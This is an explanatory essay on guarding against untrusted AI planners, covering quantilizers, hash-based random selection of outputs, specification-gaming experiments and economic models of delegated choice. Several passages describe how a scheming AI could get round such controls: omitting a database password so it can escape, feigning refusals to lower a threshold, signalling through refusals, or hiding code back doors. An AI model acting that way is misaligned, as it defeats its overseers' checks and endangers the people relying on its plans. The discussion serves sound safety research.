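A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, γ, which gives the probability of each action under a process people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), in its summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal. It keeps the best ones, up to a share *q* of the total probability, and draws one of those at random in proportion to γ. If *q* is 0.1, it draws from the best tenth, by probability, of the actions a person might take.

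The base probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to *q*, so it divides each of them by *q* to make them add up to 1. An action that straddles the cut-off gets less than this, and all lower-ranked actions get zero. For every action *a*, therefore,

P(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* would do in ways the goal leaves out, where *c*(*a*) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

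expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the base distribution ÷ *q*

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. If one in a million of the hospital plans that people write would pollute the water supply, a 0.01-quantilizer picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 draws. But the limit is useful only for rare harms. If 7% of the plans would put the hospital on contaminated land, the limit is 700%, which guarantees nothing.

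Taylor also showed that a quantilizer is the best method with this guarantee. All the harm might come from a single action, so a system that must respect the limit for every possible kind of harm can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*. It then serves its goal best by raising the probability of the highest-ranked actions as much as that allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

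A commenter on *Explained simply*, an introduction to the idea, considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because modern RLHF already penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. That penalty uses the KL divergence, an average that can stay modest even when one rare answer becomes hundreds of times more likely, as the best-of-*n* calculations showed. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each individual answer can become.

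### Where the guarantee runs out

The proof assumes that the stated goal leaves out harms but no large benefits. Suppose ordinary actions have enormous hidden benefits and harms that cancel on average. People acting as usual then cause no net harm, but a quantilizer could lose the benefits and multiply the harms. *When to use quantilization* shows that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. The post adds that real actions can have astronomical benefits and harms, and leaves open whether any important task meets Taylor's assumption.

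*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks whose stated reward was a poor measure of the real aim. A car between two hills was rewarded for being far to the right rather than for reaching the finish line, and a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward rather than for moving forward. In video pinball, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and Carey penalized this in the real score but not in the stated one.

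Programs that maximised the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks and got poor real scores. The quantilizers, which learned only from the human demonstrations with the highest stated reward, did better in every task. Compared with a program that imitated all the demonstrations, quantilizers with *q* at 0.01 did clearly better in the robot task but somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The results are stronger evidence for staying close to human behaviour than for quantilizing.

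Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a system draws each action from the top half of its options, no single action becomes more than twice as likely, but a particular sequence of 20 actions can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

The most serious limitation concerns tasks that people can't do themselves. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats best-of-*n* sampling as a simple quantilizer. A single sample from a model of a good human is very unlikely to contain either a plan to take over the world or a solution to a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. If people would find the solution once in a trillion attempts, *q* has to be about one in a trillion, and the upper bound on harm rises to a trillion times the base level.

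Somebody would also have to draw about a trillion samples. A powerful search program could find the rare acceptable plans faster, but people could no longer tell whether it had drawn one at random or chosen the one that scored best on its own objective.

### Making an optimizer answer from a random subset

In *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Simon Fischer proposed a way to get a nearly random draw from an untrusted optimizer. People first write a test that a computer can run on any output. *S* is the set of outputs that pass, and *D* is the dangerous part of *S*. In the worst case, the optimizer can find any output in *S* and would choose one from *D* if it could answer freely.

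Before asking the optimizer for an output, people pick at random a hash function that gives every possible output a number from 0 to *m* − 1. They rule out all outputs except those numbered 0, so each output survives with probability 1/*m*. They tell the optimizer which function they picked so that it can search the survivors for an acceptable output. They can then check its answer by running the test and calculating the hash. They aim to make *m* large enough that no dangerous output survives but small enough that some acceptable ones do.

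The first risk is that a dangerous output survives. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(something in *D* survives) ≤ |*D*|/*m*

The second risk is that nothing acceptable survives. Let *N* be the number of acceptable survivors, which has a mean of μ = |*S*|/*m*. Each acceptable output adds (1/*m*)(1 − 1/*m*) to the variance of *N*, which is less than 1/*m*. The hash function treats any two outputs independently, so these variances add up to less than |*S*|/*m*, which is μ. Chebyshev's inequality states that a quantity lies at least a distance *t* from its mean with a probability of at most its variance divided by *t*². If nothing survives, *N* is zero and lies a distance μ from its mean. So

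P(nothing in *S* survives) ≤ μ/μ² = *m*/|*S*|

Suppose there are 2⁶⁰ acceptable outputs and 2²⁰ of them are dangerous.

| *m* | Acceptable outputs left, on average | Chance that a dangerous one survives, at most | Chance that nothing acceptable survives, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2³⁰ | 2³⁰ (30 bits) | 0.1% | one in a billion |
| 2⁴⁰ | 2²⁰ (20 bits) | one in a million | one in a million |
| 2⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰ (10 bits) | one in a billion | 0.1% |
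| 2⁵⁸ | 4 (2 bits) | one in 275 billion | 25% |

With *m* at 2⁴⁰, both risks are at most about one in a million. The optimizer can still choose from about a million outputs and submit the one with the largest gain for it, though nearly always all of them are harmless. If its gains are normally distributed, the best of a random million is about 4.9 standard deviations above average, compared with 8.8 for the best in the whole of *S*. The hash therefore removes two-thirds of the bits but less than half of the gain. If the gains have the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier for comparison, the hash divides the best gain by about 10,000, so it helps most where free choice would be most dangerous.

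As *m* approaches |*S*|, only about one acceptable output remains, so the optimizer has almost no choice and the result is close to a uniform draw from *S*. Fischer notes that this approximates a quantilizer whose base distribution makes every possible output equally likely. Drawing from another distribution would require assigning a weight to each output and justifying the weights, as with the samplers for electoral maps.

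The hash is for an optimizer that may have aims of its own. An optimizer that reliably followed instructions wouldn't need the hash, because people could give all acceptable outputs the same score, add random noise, and let it maximise the result. Fischer considers the hash a last resort even for an untrusted optimizer, since he would prefer that nobody built such a system.

### Texts and plans

The hash function assigns a number to each text, and one plan can be written as many different texts. If a plan has forty places where either of two words would do, there are 2⁴⁰ ways to write it. If every plan has that many versions, 2²⁰ dangerous plans become 2⁶⁰ dangerous texts, and about a million of them survive when *m* is 2⁴⁰. People who set *m* by counting plans would therefore set it far too low.

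Fischer took the idea from blockchains, where computers keep altering a block of data until its hash meets a condition. An optimizer could do the same with its favourite plan by changing individual words. To restore the original protection, people would have to raise *m* to 2⁸⁰. Even an honest optimizer that could find survivors only by trial and error would then have to try about 10²⁴ acceptable texts to find one.

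The council could have the optimizer fill in a form and hash only the entries, so that rewording a plan wouldn't change its hash. But if the form allows just 800 combinations, the council can list the acceptable ones and draw one at random itself. The hash is useful only when there are too many acceptable plans to list and each differs in substance from the others. Computer code in a strict format may meet both conditions, but plans in ordinary language mostly don't.

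### One choice between two databases

Fischer's method is meant to stop an optimizer from putting something harmful into a plan. The writer Gwern argued in the comments that this was the wrong danger to guard against. Gwern thought a plan was more likely to leave something out, because computer systems are insecure unless someone works hard to secure them.

He imagined asking an AI system for a plan to cure cancer, with every safeguard in place. The plan rents cloud computers, runs protein-modelling software on them and stores results and backups in MongoDB databases. People run the request dozens of times, read every step and inspect the system's internal workings, but find no trace of a plot. They start the project, and the next day strangers are sharing copies of the AI system. None of the plans included setting a new password for the databases, so anyone who knew the default one could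 copy the backups. The system had foreseen the problem but didn't mention it, because passwords have nothing to do with curing cancer.

Fischer replied that removing deliberate sabotage would still be extremely useful, since people would then have to guard only against accidents and other people, not an adversary far cleverer than themselves. In this case, Fischer said, they could have kept the AI system off the internet and run the cancer project on other machines. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway.

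The hash can't fix an omission that most acceptable plans share. If 99% of the plans that pass the test leave the default password in place, a random draw will pick such a plan 99% of the time, even though nobody intended harm. People could add a password requirement to the test, but only if they think of it.

Gwern then changed the example to show how much damage one bit of deliberate choice could do. The plan has to name a database, and MongoDB and PostgreSQL are both respectable choices. In his account, PostgreSQL had already fixed the problem with default passwords, so an AI system that wanted to escape would choose MongoDB every time and give truthful reasons, such as its flexibility. A reviewer would see nothing wrong, yet that one choice would raise the chance of a leak from zero to nearly one.

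Another commenter objected that this is far more than one bit of choice in Fischer's sense. When the hash leaves two acceptable outputs, the optimizer chooses between two complete plans picked by chance, so it can't decide one detail and keep everything else as it likes. Fischer agreed and took the example as a sign that measuring optimization in bits is subtler than it looks.

Suppose half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB. An optimizer that can choose the database freely can get MongoDB every time. If it must choose between two random plans, it can get MongoDB only when at least one of them uses it, which happens 75% of the time. This is still well above the 50% for a single random plan, but the two plans will also differ in many other ways that the optimizer can't control.

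The objection holds when two plans survive, but with *m* at 2⁴⁰, about a million do. The optimizer could almost certainly find one that uses MongoDB. If the details vary independently and each has two equally common options, it could choose the options it wants for any 17 of them at once. A reviewer who fears a few decisive details should therefore leave only a handful of survivors and accept a higher chance that none is acceptable.

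### When the optimizer declines to answer

Nobody knows exactly how large *S* is, so people may set *m* so high that even an honest optimizer finds nothing to submit. Lowering *m* and asking again rewards an optimizer for pretending that it found nothing, because it can keep declining until *m* is low enough for a dangerous output to survive.

Suppose people start with *m* at 2⁴⁰ in the example above, and after each refusal they halve *m* and pick a new hash function. If the functions behave completely at random, there is about an 86% chance that a dangerous output has survived at least once by the time *m* reaches 2²⁰, after twenty halvings that may each have seemed reasonable.

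If people were sure that *S* contained 2⁶⁰ outputs, the first refusal would alert them, because an honest optimizer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding nothing. A refusal is ambiguous only when they are unsure how large *S* is. Fischer suggests estimating its size from similar problems with known solutions, and comparing different optimizers, since one that finds an answer exposes another that reported none. The comparison fails if every sufficiently capable optimizer refuses the same questions.

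One commenter preferred to start with a very large *m* and lower it slowly. People would get a series of refusals and then an answer from an optimizer that had only a couple of bits of choice. When Fischer repeated his warning about withheld answers, the commenter replied that people should stop using an optimizer that withholds them, though they would first have to find out that it was doing so.

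Fixing a minimum value of *m* before the first question would limit the danger. Halving *m* from 2⁶⁰ to a minimum of 2⁴⁰ takes 21 questions, and the total chance that a dangerous output ever survives stays below two in a million. People need only an upper estimate of |*D*| to choose the minimum. But an optimizer can still gain by waiting. An honest one would answer near the start, when one or two acceptable outputs survive, but if it waited until *m* reached the minimum, it could choose among a million.

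An optimizer can also send information by refusing to answer. Another commenter pointed out that each choice to answer or refuse conveys one bit, and wondered whether a thousand bytes sent this way would be enough to take over the world. Scrapping every optimizer that refuses would discourage this, unless later optimizers cooperated with earlier ones. Fischer thought the problem could be worse than the commenter suggested if people let an optimizer trick them into asking many questions.

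### How rare dangerous outputs must be

Multiplying the two limits on risk gives

(|*D*|/*m*) × (*m*/|*S*|) = |*D*|/|*S*|

so changing *m* only trades one risk for the other. When the two limits are equal, each is the square root of the dangerous share of *S*.

| Dangerous share of acceptable outputs | Each limit, when they are equal |
|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) | one in a million |
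| one in a million | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 71% |

A fully random hash function would do better, because the derivation for *S* used only pairwise independence. With one, if an average of 14 acceptable outputs survive, the chance that none survives is under one in a million, and the chance that a dangerous one survives is at most 14 times the dangerous share. However, people must know the size of *S* quite precisely to aim for 14 survivors. A smaller *m* leaves the optimizer more choice but works with a much rougher estimate of that size.

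Fischer gives a reason to expect the dangerous share to be tiny. In his view, an output is dangerous only if somebody selected it for an aim that conflicts with the user's, and highly selected outputs are rare. A plan to take over the world is so hard to devise that very few outputs that pass a test for something else should also be such a plan. He adds that the goal must not be so ambitious that a large share of the successful outputs would do harm anyway.

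The argument is convincing for some tasks. One commenter worried about a back door in code that no ordinary test would find, one that depended on an obscure compiler bug and a hardware timing fault. Fischer thought his method was well suited to this case, because such a combination should be very rare among all valid versions of the program. Another commenter thought asking for a formal proof of a theorem came close to being safe, but added that formal proofs wouldn't save the world.

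Other commenters doubted that dangerous outputs are rare where it matters most. One thought the method very useful for modest goals but not for preventing an AI catastrophe, since most actions that would do so involve technology that could easily take over the world. Gwern's example is a further difficulty, because plans that leave a default password in place are dangerous even though nobody selected them for harm, and they may be the majority.

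### Random plans for superhuman goals

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a stronger claim about a plan drawn at random from all the plans that could be written down, weighted by length. He claimed that if all we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. His example of such a goal is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer.

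Bensinger argues that the goal is so hard that most plans that achieve it involve gaining enough knowledge and technical ability to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats. People need food, water and air that the plan could use for something else, and they might interfere with it, for example by building a rival AI. The thesis that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence. Bensinger applies it to the plans themselves, so the danger doesn't depend on whether the system that produces them has hostile motives. He accepts that some successful plans are safe but believes the vast majority aren't.

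If Bensinger is right, *D* is nearly all of *S* for such goals, and random selection doesn't help. If 99% of the successful plans are lethal, a random draw is lethal 99% of the time, and any *m* that removes all the lethal plans will almost certainly remove the safe ones too. People would need a more demanding test, or a planner they trusted to look for the safe 1%.

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner criticised the claim. He argues that a statement about most plans depends on how likely each plan is, and that Bensinger's weighting by length is an assumption about how AI systems choose. An AI averse to lying will choose different plans from one that hates people. Facts about the world determine how much a planner's chance of success falls when it considers only safe plans, a loss Turner calls the alignment tax. Whether the planner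 accepts this loss depends on how it makes decisions. Turner doesn't claim that advanced AI systems would choose safe plans.

A commenter replied with an example from physics. When two equal containers of gas are connected, someone who closes the door between them will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements are that uneven. In principle, a device could track the particles and open and close the door to let them through in only one direction, but counting arrangements still explains why ordinary attempts fail. The commenter thought it was an open question whether AI plans resemble the gas.

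In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the case for AI doom to the creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. Evolution doesn't assemble proteins from scratch at random, and developers don't pick minds at random but start from existing systems and human-produced data. Gyges writes mainly about AI systems' goals, but the researcher Quintin Pope raised a similar objection to Bensinger's claim about plans. Pope argued that any training process can count as random sampling from some distribution, so Bensinger would have to show how that distribution differs from the one behind human plans and why the difference is dangerous. When a commenter answered that any difference should be enough, Pope replied that people also learn in different ways without becoming hostile to one another.

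Turner, Gyges and Pope all object to treating an AI system's choice as a random draw. Their objections carry less weight against Bensinger's claim when people really do select at random, as in Fischer's method, which deliberately makes every acceptable output equally likely to survive. If only one output survived, the method would closely resemble Bensinger's thought experiment. People could instead draw from plans that humans might write, as Taylor suggested, but such a draw would hardly ever produce a plan that could achieve a superhuman goal.

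In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes it strongly enough to show that AI systems would seek power and disempower humanity. This weakens one of Bensinger's reasons, but it doesn't show that most successful plans are safe. Neither Bensinger nor his critics measured what share of successful plans is dangerous for any task.

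For modest tasks, people could estimate the share of acceptable plans that are dangerous by drawing some at random and examining them. If none of 1,000 plans were dangerous, they could be 95% confident that the share was below about 0.3%. That would justify carrying out one random plan if they could tolerate a risk of that size, but not letting an optimizer choose among a million acceptable plans. For a superhuman goal, they would first need 1,000 successful plans that an untrusted optimizer had not chosen, and reviewers who could recognise the dangerous ones.

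## School budgets and mergers, where the reviewer can only accept or refuse

Random draws, registry rules and short lists work only if someone can impose them on the planner, and often nobody can. A competition authority can't make two companies pick their merger by lottery, and voters can't decide which budgets a school superintendent considers. These reviewers can only accept or refuse what the planner submits. Economists have studied since the 1970s how much influence this gives them. Much depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the reviewer refuses and no plan goes ahead.

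### A worse fallback widens the acceptable set

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) treats this vote as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the model, the official wants the largest budget he can get and knows what the voters want. If voters refuse his proposal, the schools get a fallback budget set by law, which he can't change.

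Suppose the voters want to spend 100, the fallback is 60, and they dislike overspending and underspending equally. The fallback misses their target by 40, so they accept any budget from 60 to 140. The official proposes 140 and keeps the whole gain from the agreement, leaving the voters no better off than if they had refused.

| Fallback | Budgets the voters accept | Result | Distance from what voters want |
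|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 to 140 | 140 | 40 |
| 90 | 90 to 110 | 110 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 80 to 120 | 120, the fallback itself | 20 |

Lowering the fallback from 60 to 0 raises the number of acceptable whole-number budgets from 81 to 201. This adds only 1.3 bits to the official's choice but raises overspending from 40 to 100.

Romer and Rosenthal prove a more general version, which assumes only that each voter has a favourite budget and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose a voter prefers a proposal of 130 to a fallback of 60. His favourite must be above 60, so he likes a fallback of 50 even less and still votes for 130. A larger proposal therefore never loses votes when the fallback is lowered. As long as the fallback stays below what the median voter wants, lowering it either benefits the official or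 leaves the official no worse off.

The same logic applies to a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, although the best replacement by standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't depend on the old bridge's condition. Romer and Rosenthal also warned against zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the U.S. Congress that would have required federal programmes to justify their spending from zero. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but when most legislators would never let a programme lapse, a fallback of zero strengthens the agency that proposes its budget.

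### Votes in Oregon's school districts

Oregon was a good place to test the model because the fallback varied widely between districts for reasons that current officials didn't control. The fallback was the amount a district could levy without a vote, which depended on its spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year. In some districts it was too low to keep the schools open, and a few closed them for several months after voters refused a budget.

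In *If at First You Don't Succeed* (1982), Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal analysed how 111 districts voted on their 1971–72 budgets. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with a fallback just below this level proposed about 14% more spending than districts just above it. Given the standard error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

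Above the threshold, a 10% higher fallback went with proposals about 1.8% higher, whereas the simple model predicts lower ones. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had extended the model to cases where the official doesn't know who will vote, and in that version a higher fallback could raise or lower the proposal. The Oregon figures are good evidence that officials gain from a fallback nobody would accept, but they don't support the smooth relationship in the table.

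Voters' beliefs about the fallback seem to have mattered as much as the fallback itself. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student regardless of how residents voted. Ladha and colleagues estimated from spending patterns, without surveying voters, that voters overlooked about 97% of this money. If they are right, officials could add the aid to their budgets, which raised proposed spending by about 30%, and voters thought that refusing would leave schools much poorer than it really would. If voters had been fully informed, nearly every district would have been above the threshold.

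Officials could try again after a refusal. Voters passed 69 of the 111 budgets at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. The extended model predicts that officials start high and come down, but the Oregon officials hardly lowered their proposals. Of the 42 who lost the first vote, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. The average proposal fell from $985 to $973 per student. Ladha and colleagues suggest that supporters turned out in larger numbers, and some opponents changed their minds, as closure came nearer.

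Oregon later changed the rule so that, from 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters refused a budget could still spend at least as much as in the previous year, without an adjustment for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared budgets under the two rules in *The twilight of the setter?* and reported that the new "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. A change of rule within one state is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts, though other things may also have changed in those years.

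### Why the best rule refuses some good projects

The voters in the model accept anything at least as good as the fallback. A reviewer who can commit to a rule in advance can do better by accepting fewer proposals. Mark Armstrong and Vickers (2008) reached this result in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, starting from a debate about mergers. This is not the Stuart Armstrong who proposed the oracle designs. Many economists think a competition authority should approve any merger that raises total welfare, meaning profits plus consumers' gains, but most authorities look mainly at consumers. Suppose a company could propose either of two mergers, but not both.

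| | Profit | Consumers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger A | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Merger B | 6 | 5 | 11 |

If the authority approves any merger that raises total welfare, the company proposes A. If it refuses every merger that hurts consumers, the company proposes B, and total welfare is higher by 4. An authority that cares only about total welfare should therefore act as if it cared only about consumers, at least when the company has both options. If A is the only merger available, refusing it forgoes a gain of 7. Refusing A is worthwhile if the chance that B is also available exceeds 7/11, or about 64%.

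In the general model, the planner has an uncertain number of projects, each with a value to the planner and a value to the reviewer. The reviewer can see both values for the project submitted but knows nothing about the others. He announces in advance which combinations of values he will accept.

Suppose the reviewer starts by accepting every project worth more than zero to him, then begins to refuse those barely above zero. He loses almost nothing with each refusal, and sometimes the planner has another acceptable project to submit instead, which is probably worth clearly more than zero. The reviewer therefore gains by refusing some good projects whenever the planner sometimes has a choice. He gains more when the planner likes the refused project a lot, because the planner is then more likely to have another acceptable one.

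Armstrong and Vickers solve one case exactly. The planner's gain *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the reviewer's value anything from −1 to 1, and the two are unrelated. The number of projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If the reviewer cares only about his own value, he should accept a project when that value is at least

*r*(*u*) = μ*u* / (4 + μ*u*)

When there are ten projects on average, the reviewer should accept a project that gives the planner 0.2 only if it gives him at least 0.33, and one that gives the planner 1 only if it gives him at least 0.71. The next table shows the reviewer's average result under this rule and three others.

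| Average number of projects | He accepts anything above 0 | Best fixed cut-off | Best rule | He sees all projects and chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A reviewer who accepts every good project gains at most 0.5 on average, however many projects the planner finds, because the planner chooses among the acceptable ones without considering the reviewer's gain. If the reviewer applies a strict rule, he also benefits when the planner finds more projects. A single cut-off that doesn't depend on the planner's gain does nearly as well as the best rule.

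The rule works only if the planner believes that the reviewer will stick to it. Once a planner claims to have no other project to offer, the reviewer is tempted to accept any project worth more than zero. A planner that expects the reviewer to give in will submit its favourite project and wait.

Armstrong and Vickers also consider a planner that has to work to find projects. The reviewer may then want to accept some projects that are slightly bad for him, because a planner that expects too many refusals stops looking.

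### A stricter test for larger mergers

A competition authority rarely knows what a merger is worth to the companies, but it knows how large the companies are. *Merger Policy with Merger Choice* (Nocke and Whinston, 2013) studies an authority that wants to protect consumers when companies choose among several possible mergers. In the model, companies always propose the larger of two mergers when it is better for consumers, but sometimes also when it is worse. The best policy is therefore to set a tougher standard for larger mergers.

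The authority can be more lenient with a small merger, because the company would have proposed a larger one if it had one that was better for consumers. A large merger gives no similar evidence that the company lacked a better alternative. The authority only needs to know whether the company is likely to prefer larger mergers, not which alternatives it passed over.

In an earlier draft, Nocke and Whinston (2011) express the rule using the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares. If the merged company keeps both partners' shares, a merger raises the index by twice the product of those shares. A company with 20% of the market would raise it by 200 points if it bought a rival with 5%, and by 600 points if it bought one with 15%. The authority should demand a larger benefit to consumers from the second purchase. They call the calculation naive because shares change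 after a merger, but the authority needs only the current shares to do it.

Size also matters when companies can't choose between partners. *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct‐Firm Oligopoly* (Nocke, 2025) finds that larger partners need larger cost savings to leave consumers no worse off. Each company in its model can take part in at most one possible merger, so the authority can judge each merger by its immediate effect on consumers and has no reason to refuse mergers that help them. Both results are proofs about model industries, so they don't measure how far real companies' proposals lean towards larger mergers.

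### A cut-off that secures half of the best result

The rules of Armstrong and Vickers depend on the details of each case. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much a reviewer can count on in every case. Their planner draws *n* candidate plans independently from a distribution and submits one. The reviewer knows *n* and the distribution, and he can see what the submitted plan is worth to him. No plan is worth less to him than the fallback, which counts as zero. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, whatever the planner wants, the reviewer can accept only plans that meet some fixed cut-off and get, on average, at least half of what he would get by choosing the best of all *n* candidates himself.

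The proof comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees prizes one at a time and must take each one or give it up for good. A prophet sees them all in advance and takes the largest. By the "prophet inequality", a gambler with the right cut-off wins on average at least half as much as the prophet. Delegation becomes the same game if we line up the planner's candidates from most to least preferred. The planner submits the first one that the reviewer will accept, just as the gambler takes the first prize above his cut-off. The planner's preferences determine only the order, and the inequality holds for any order.

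To see where the half comes from, let *M* be the value of the best candidate, and set the cut-off θ at the median of *M*. (This ignores ties, which need a little extra care.)

1. There is a 50% chance that at least one candidate passes. The reviewer then gets at least θ, so this part is worth θ/2 on average.
2. Call the amount by which a candidate exceeds θ its surplus, with zero for candidates that fail. If a candidate passes and no other does, the planner has to submit it, and the reviewer gets its full surplus. The chance that all the others fail is at least 50%, because that is the chance that every candidate fails. The draws are independent, so the reviewer gets on average at least half of each candidate's surplus.
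3. All the surpluses together are at least as large as the best candidate's. The total is therefore at least θ/2 + E(max(*M* − θ, 0))/2, which is at least E(*M*)/2.

If the candidates can come from different distributions, no fixed rule can guarantee the reviewer more than half of what he would average by searching for plans himself. Suppose an ordinary plan worth 1 is always available, an excellent one worth 100 is available 1% of the time, and the planner prefers the ordinary one. A reviewer who accepts both always gets 1. If he accepts only the excellent plan, he gets 100 1% of the time, which also averages 1. If he searched himself, he would average 1.99.

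If the planner's gain is unrelated to the reviewer's value, the guarantee from a fixed cut-off rises to 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%. If the reviewer can also see the planner's gain, he can set a higher bar for plans that the planner likes more, as Armstrong and Vickers recommend, and the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. The proven figure is lower when there are few candidates, and exceeds 63% only from about 40. These guarantees are minimums, and typical results can be much better. In the example with ten projects on average, the best fixed cut-off gave 0.69 out of a possible 0.80, or 87%.

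Kleinberg and Kleinberg also cover a case closer to the hospital, in which everyone knows the options but only a costly investigation shows which are feasible. The reviewer can again secure half the ideal, using a rule that accounts for each option's cost and its chance of being feasible. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, extended the approach to a large class of problems in which the planner investigates uncertain options. In each problem, the reviewer can secure some fixed fraction of the ideal.

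They also found that deciding partly at random helps the reviewer in some cases but not in the worst one. In the example above, suppose the excellent plan is worth 90% as much to the planner as the ordinary one. The reviewer could announce that he will always accept the excellent plan but accept the ordinary one only 89% of the time. The planner then submits the excellent plan whenever it can, and the reviewer averages 1.88. If the excellent plan gave the planner almost nothing, the reviewer would have to refuse the ordinary plan nearly every time to get the same effect, and his average would return to about 1. The method also fails if the planner can resubmit a plan that was refused at random.

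A cut-off at the median leaves the planner very little to choose from. With many candidates, exactly one passes in about 69% of the cases in which any pass. But half the time no plan passes, and the reviewer gets the fallback. If every plan is worth between 100 and 110 more than the fallback, this cut-off gives him an average of about 55 more than the fallback, whereas accepting everything gives him at least 100 more. A reviewer with a terrible fallback therefore does better with a low cut-off, which lets the planner choose among more plans.

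### What changes with an AI planner

The effect of the fallback carries over most directly to AI planners, because it doesn't depend on who the planner is or what it wants. If refusing an AI system's hospital plan means the city gets no hospital for five years, the council will approve plans far from what it wants. The council could first have its own staff prepare a modest plan it would be willing to build, which the AI's plan would then have to beat. It should also have someone other than the planner tell it what would happen after a refusal, since Oregon's voters apparently gave away a lot of money because they believed a refusal would cost the schools more than it did.

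Cut-offs carry over less well, because they need a reviewer who knows the value of a submitted plan. If he can only estimate it, a higher cut-off also favours plans that he overrates, as happened when a judge picked the best of many answers. The one-half guarantee also assumes that no plan is worse than the fallback. A single disaster that he failed to foresee could outweigh the gains from all the other plans.

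The reviewer also needs to know roughly how many plans the planner considers. Suppose it considers 1,000, and their values follow the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier for comparison. If the planner's wishes are unrelated to the reviewer's, the median cut-off gets the reviewer 63% of what he would get in person. If he instead sets the cut-off for ten plans, he gets 27%. If the planner considers ten plans and he sets the cut-off for 1,000, he gets 4%, because almost no plan passes.

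Competition authorities can learn from past mergers, but a new AI system has no such record. Plans from a weaker, trusted model would give some idea of the distribution of plans, but a standard based on them would probably be too low for a stronger planner, which could then choose freely among the many plans that meet it. However, whoever runs an AI planner can limit how much computing it uses, and so roughly how many plans it considers, which no authority can do to a company. The reviewer also doesn't have to accept bad plans to keep an AI searching, if the user pays for the search and the system needs no other incentive.

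Nocke and Whinston's approach may be useful when nobody knows the AI planner's aims. The council could set a stricter test for plans that give the planner things useful for almost any aim, such as money, computing power or control of other systems. The council would then refuse some good plans that need those things, and the test would not stop a planner from favouring the north of the city.

### Menus drafted by the planner

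A reviewer who dislikes take-it-or-leave-it offers might ask for several plans and choose among them. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that this can't help if the planner controls what goes into the exchange and the reviewer can adopt only plans that the planner has found. Their argument covers any exchange of messages. The reviewer could instead list every plan that the exchange could end with, and accept whichever of these the planner submits. The planner would submit the plan it would have steered the exchange towards, so the outcome would be the same.

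Armstrong and Vickers describe an exception. If the reviewer can inspect projects with little effort and knows that the planner has exactly two, he can demand to see both and take the better one. This fails when he doesn't know how many there are, or when the planner can invent more. A company with one merger in mind could easily construct another that is slightly worse for everybody.

Requiring a fixed number of real plans helps less than one might expect. Suppose the council would rank the forty acceptable hospital sites if it saw them all, but it sees only those on the planner's menu and builds on the one it likes best. The planner knows the council's ranking, and its own favourite site is unrelated to that ranking. It puts its favourite on the menu and fills the other places with sites the council likes less.

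| Sites on the menu | Chance that the planner gets its favourite | Average rank of the site built | The same, if the menu is a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 19.5 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 78% | 16 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 53% | 11 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 1 | 1 |

If the council chose from three sites drawn at random, it would build on about its tenth choice. When the planner picks the three, the council does hardly better than if the planner offered only one. Even when the planner offers half the sites, the council gets only its eleventh choice on average.

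The council can still discover a preference by looking at a menu. If it sees one northern and one southern site, it may notice for the first time that it cares which half of the city gets the jobs, and it can then insist on seeing both kinds. A planner that favors the north can meet this demand by adding the worst southern site it can find.

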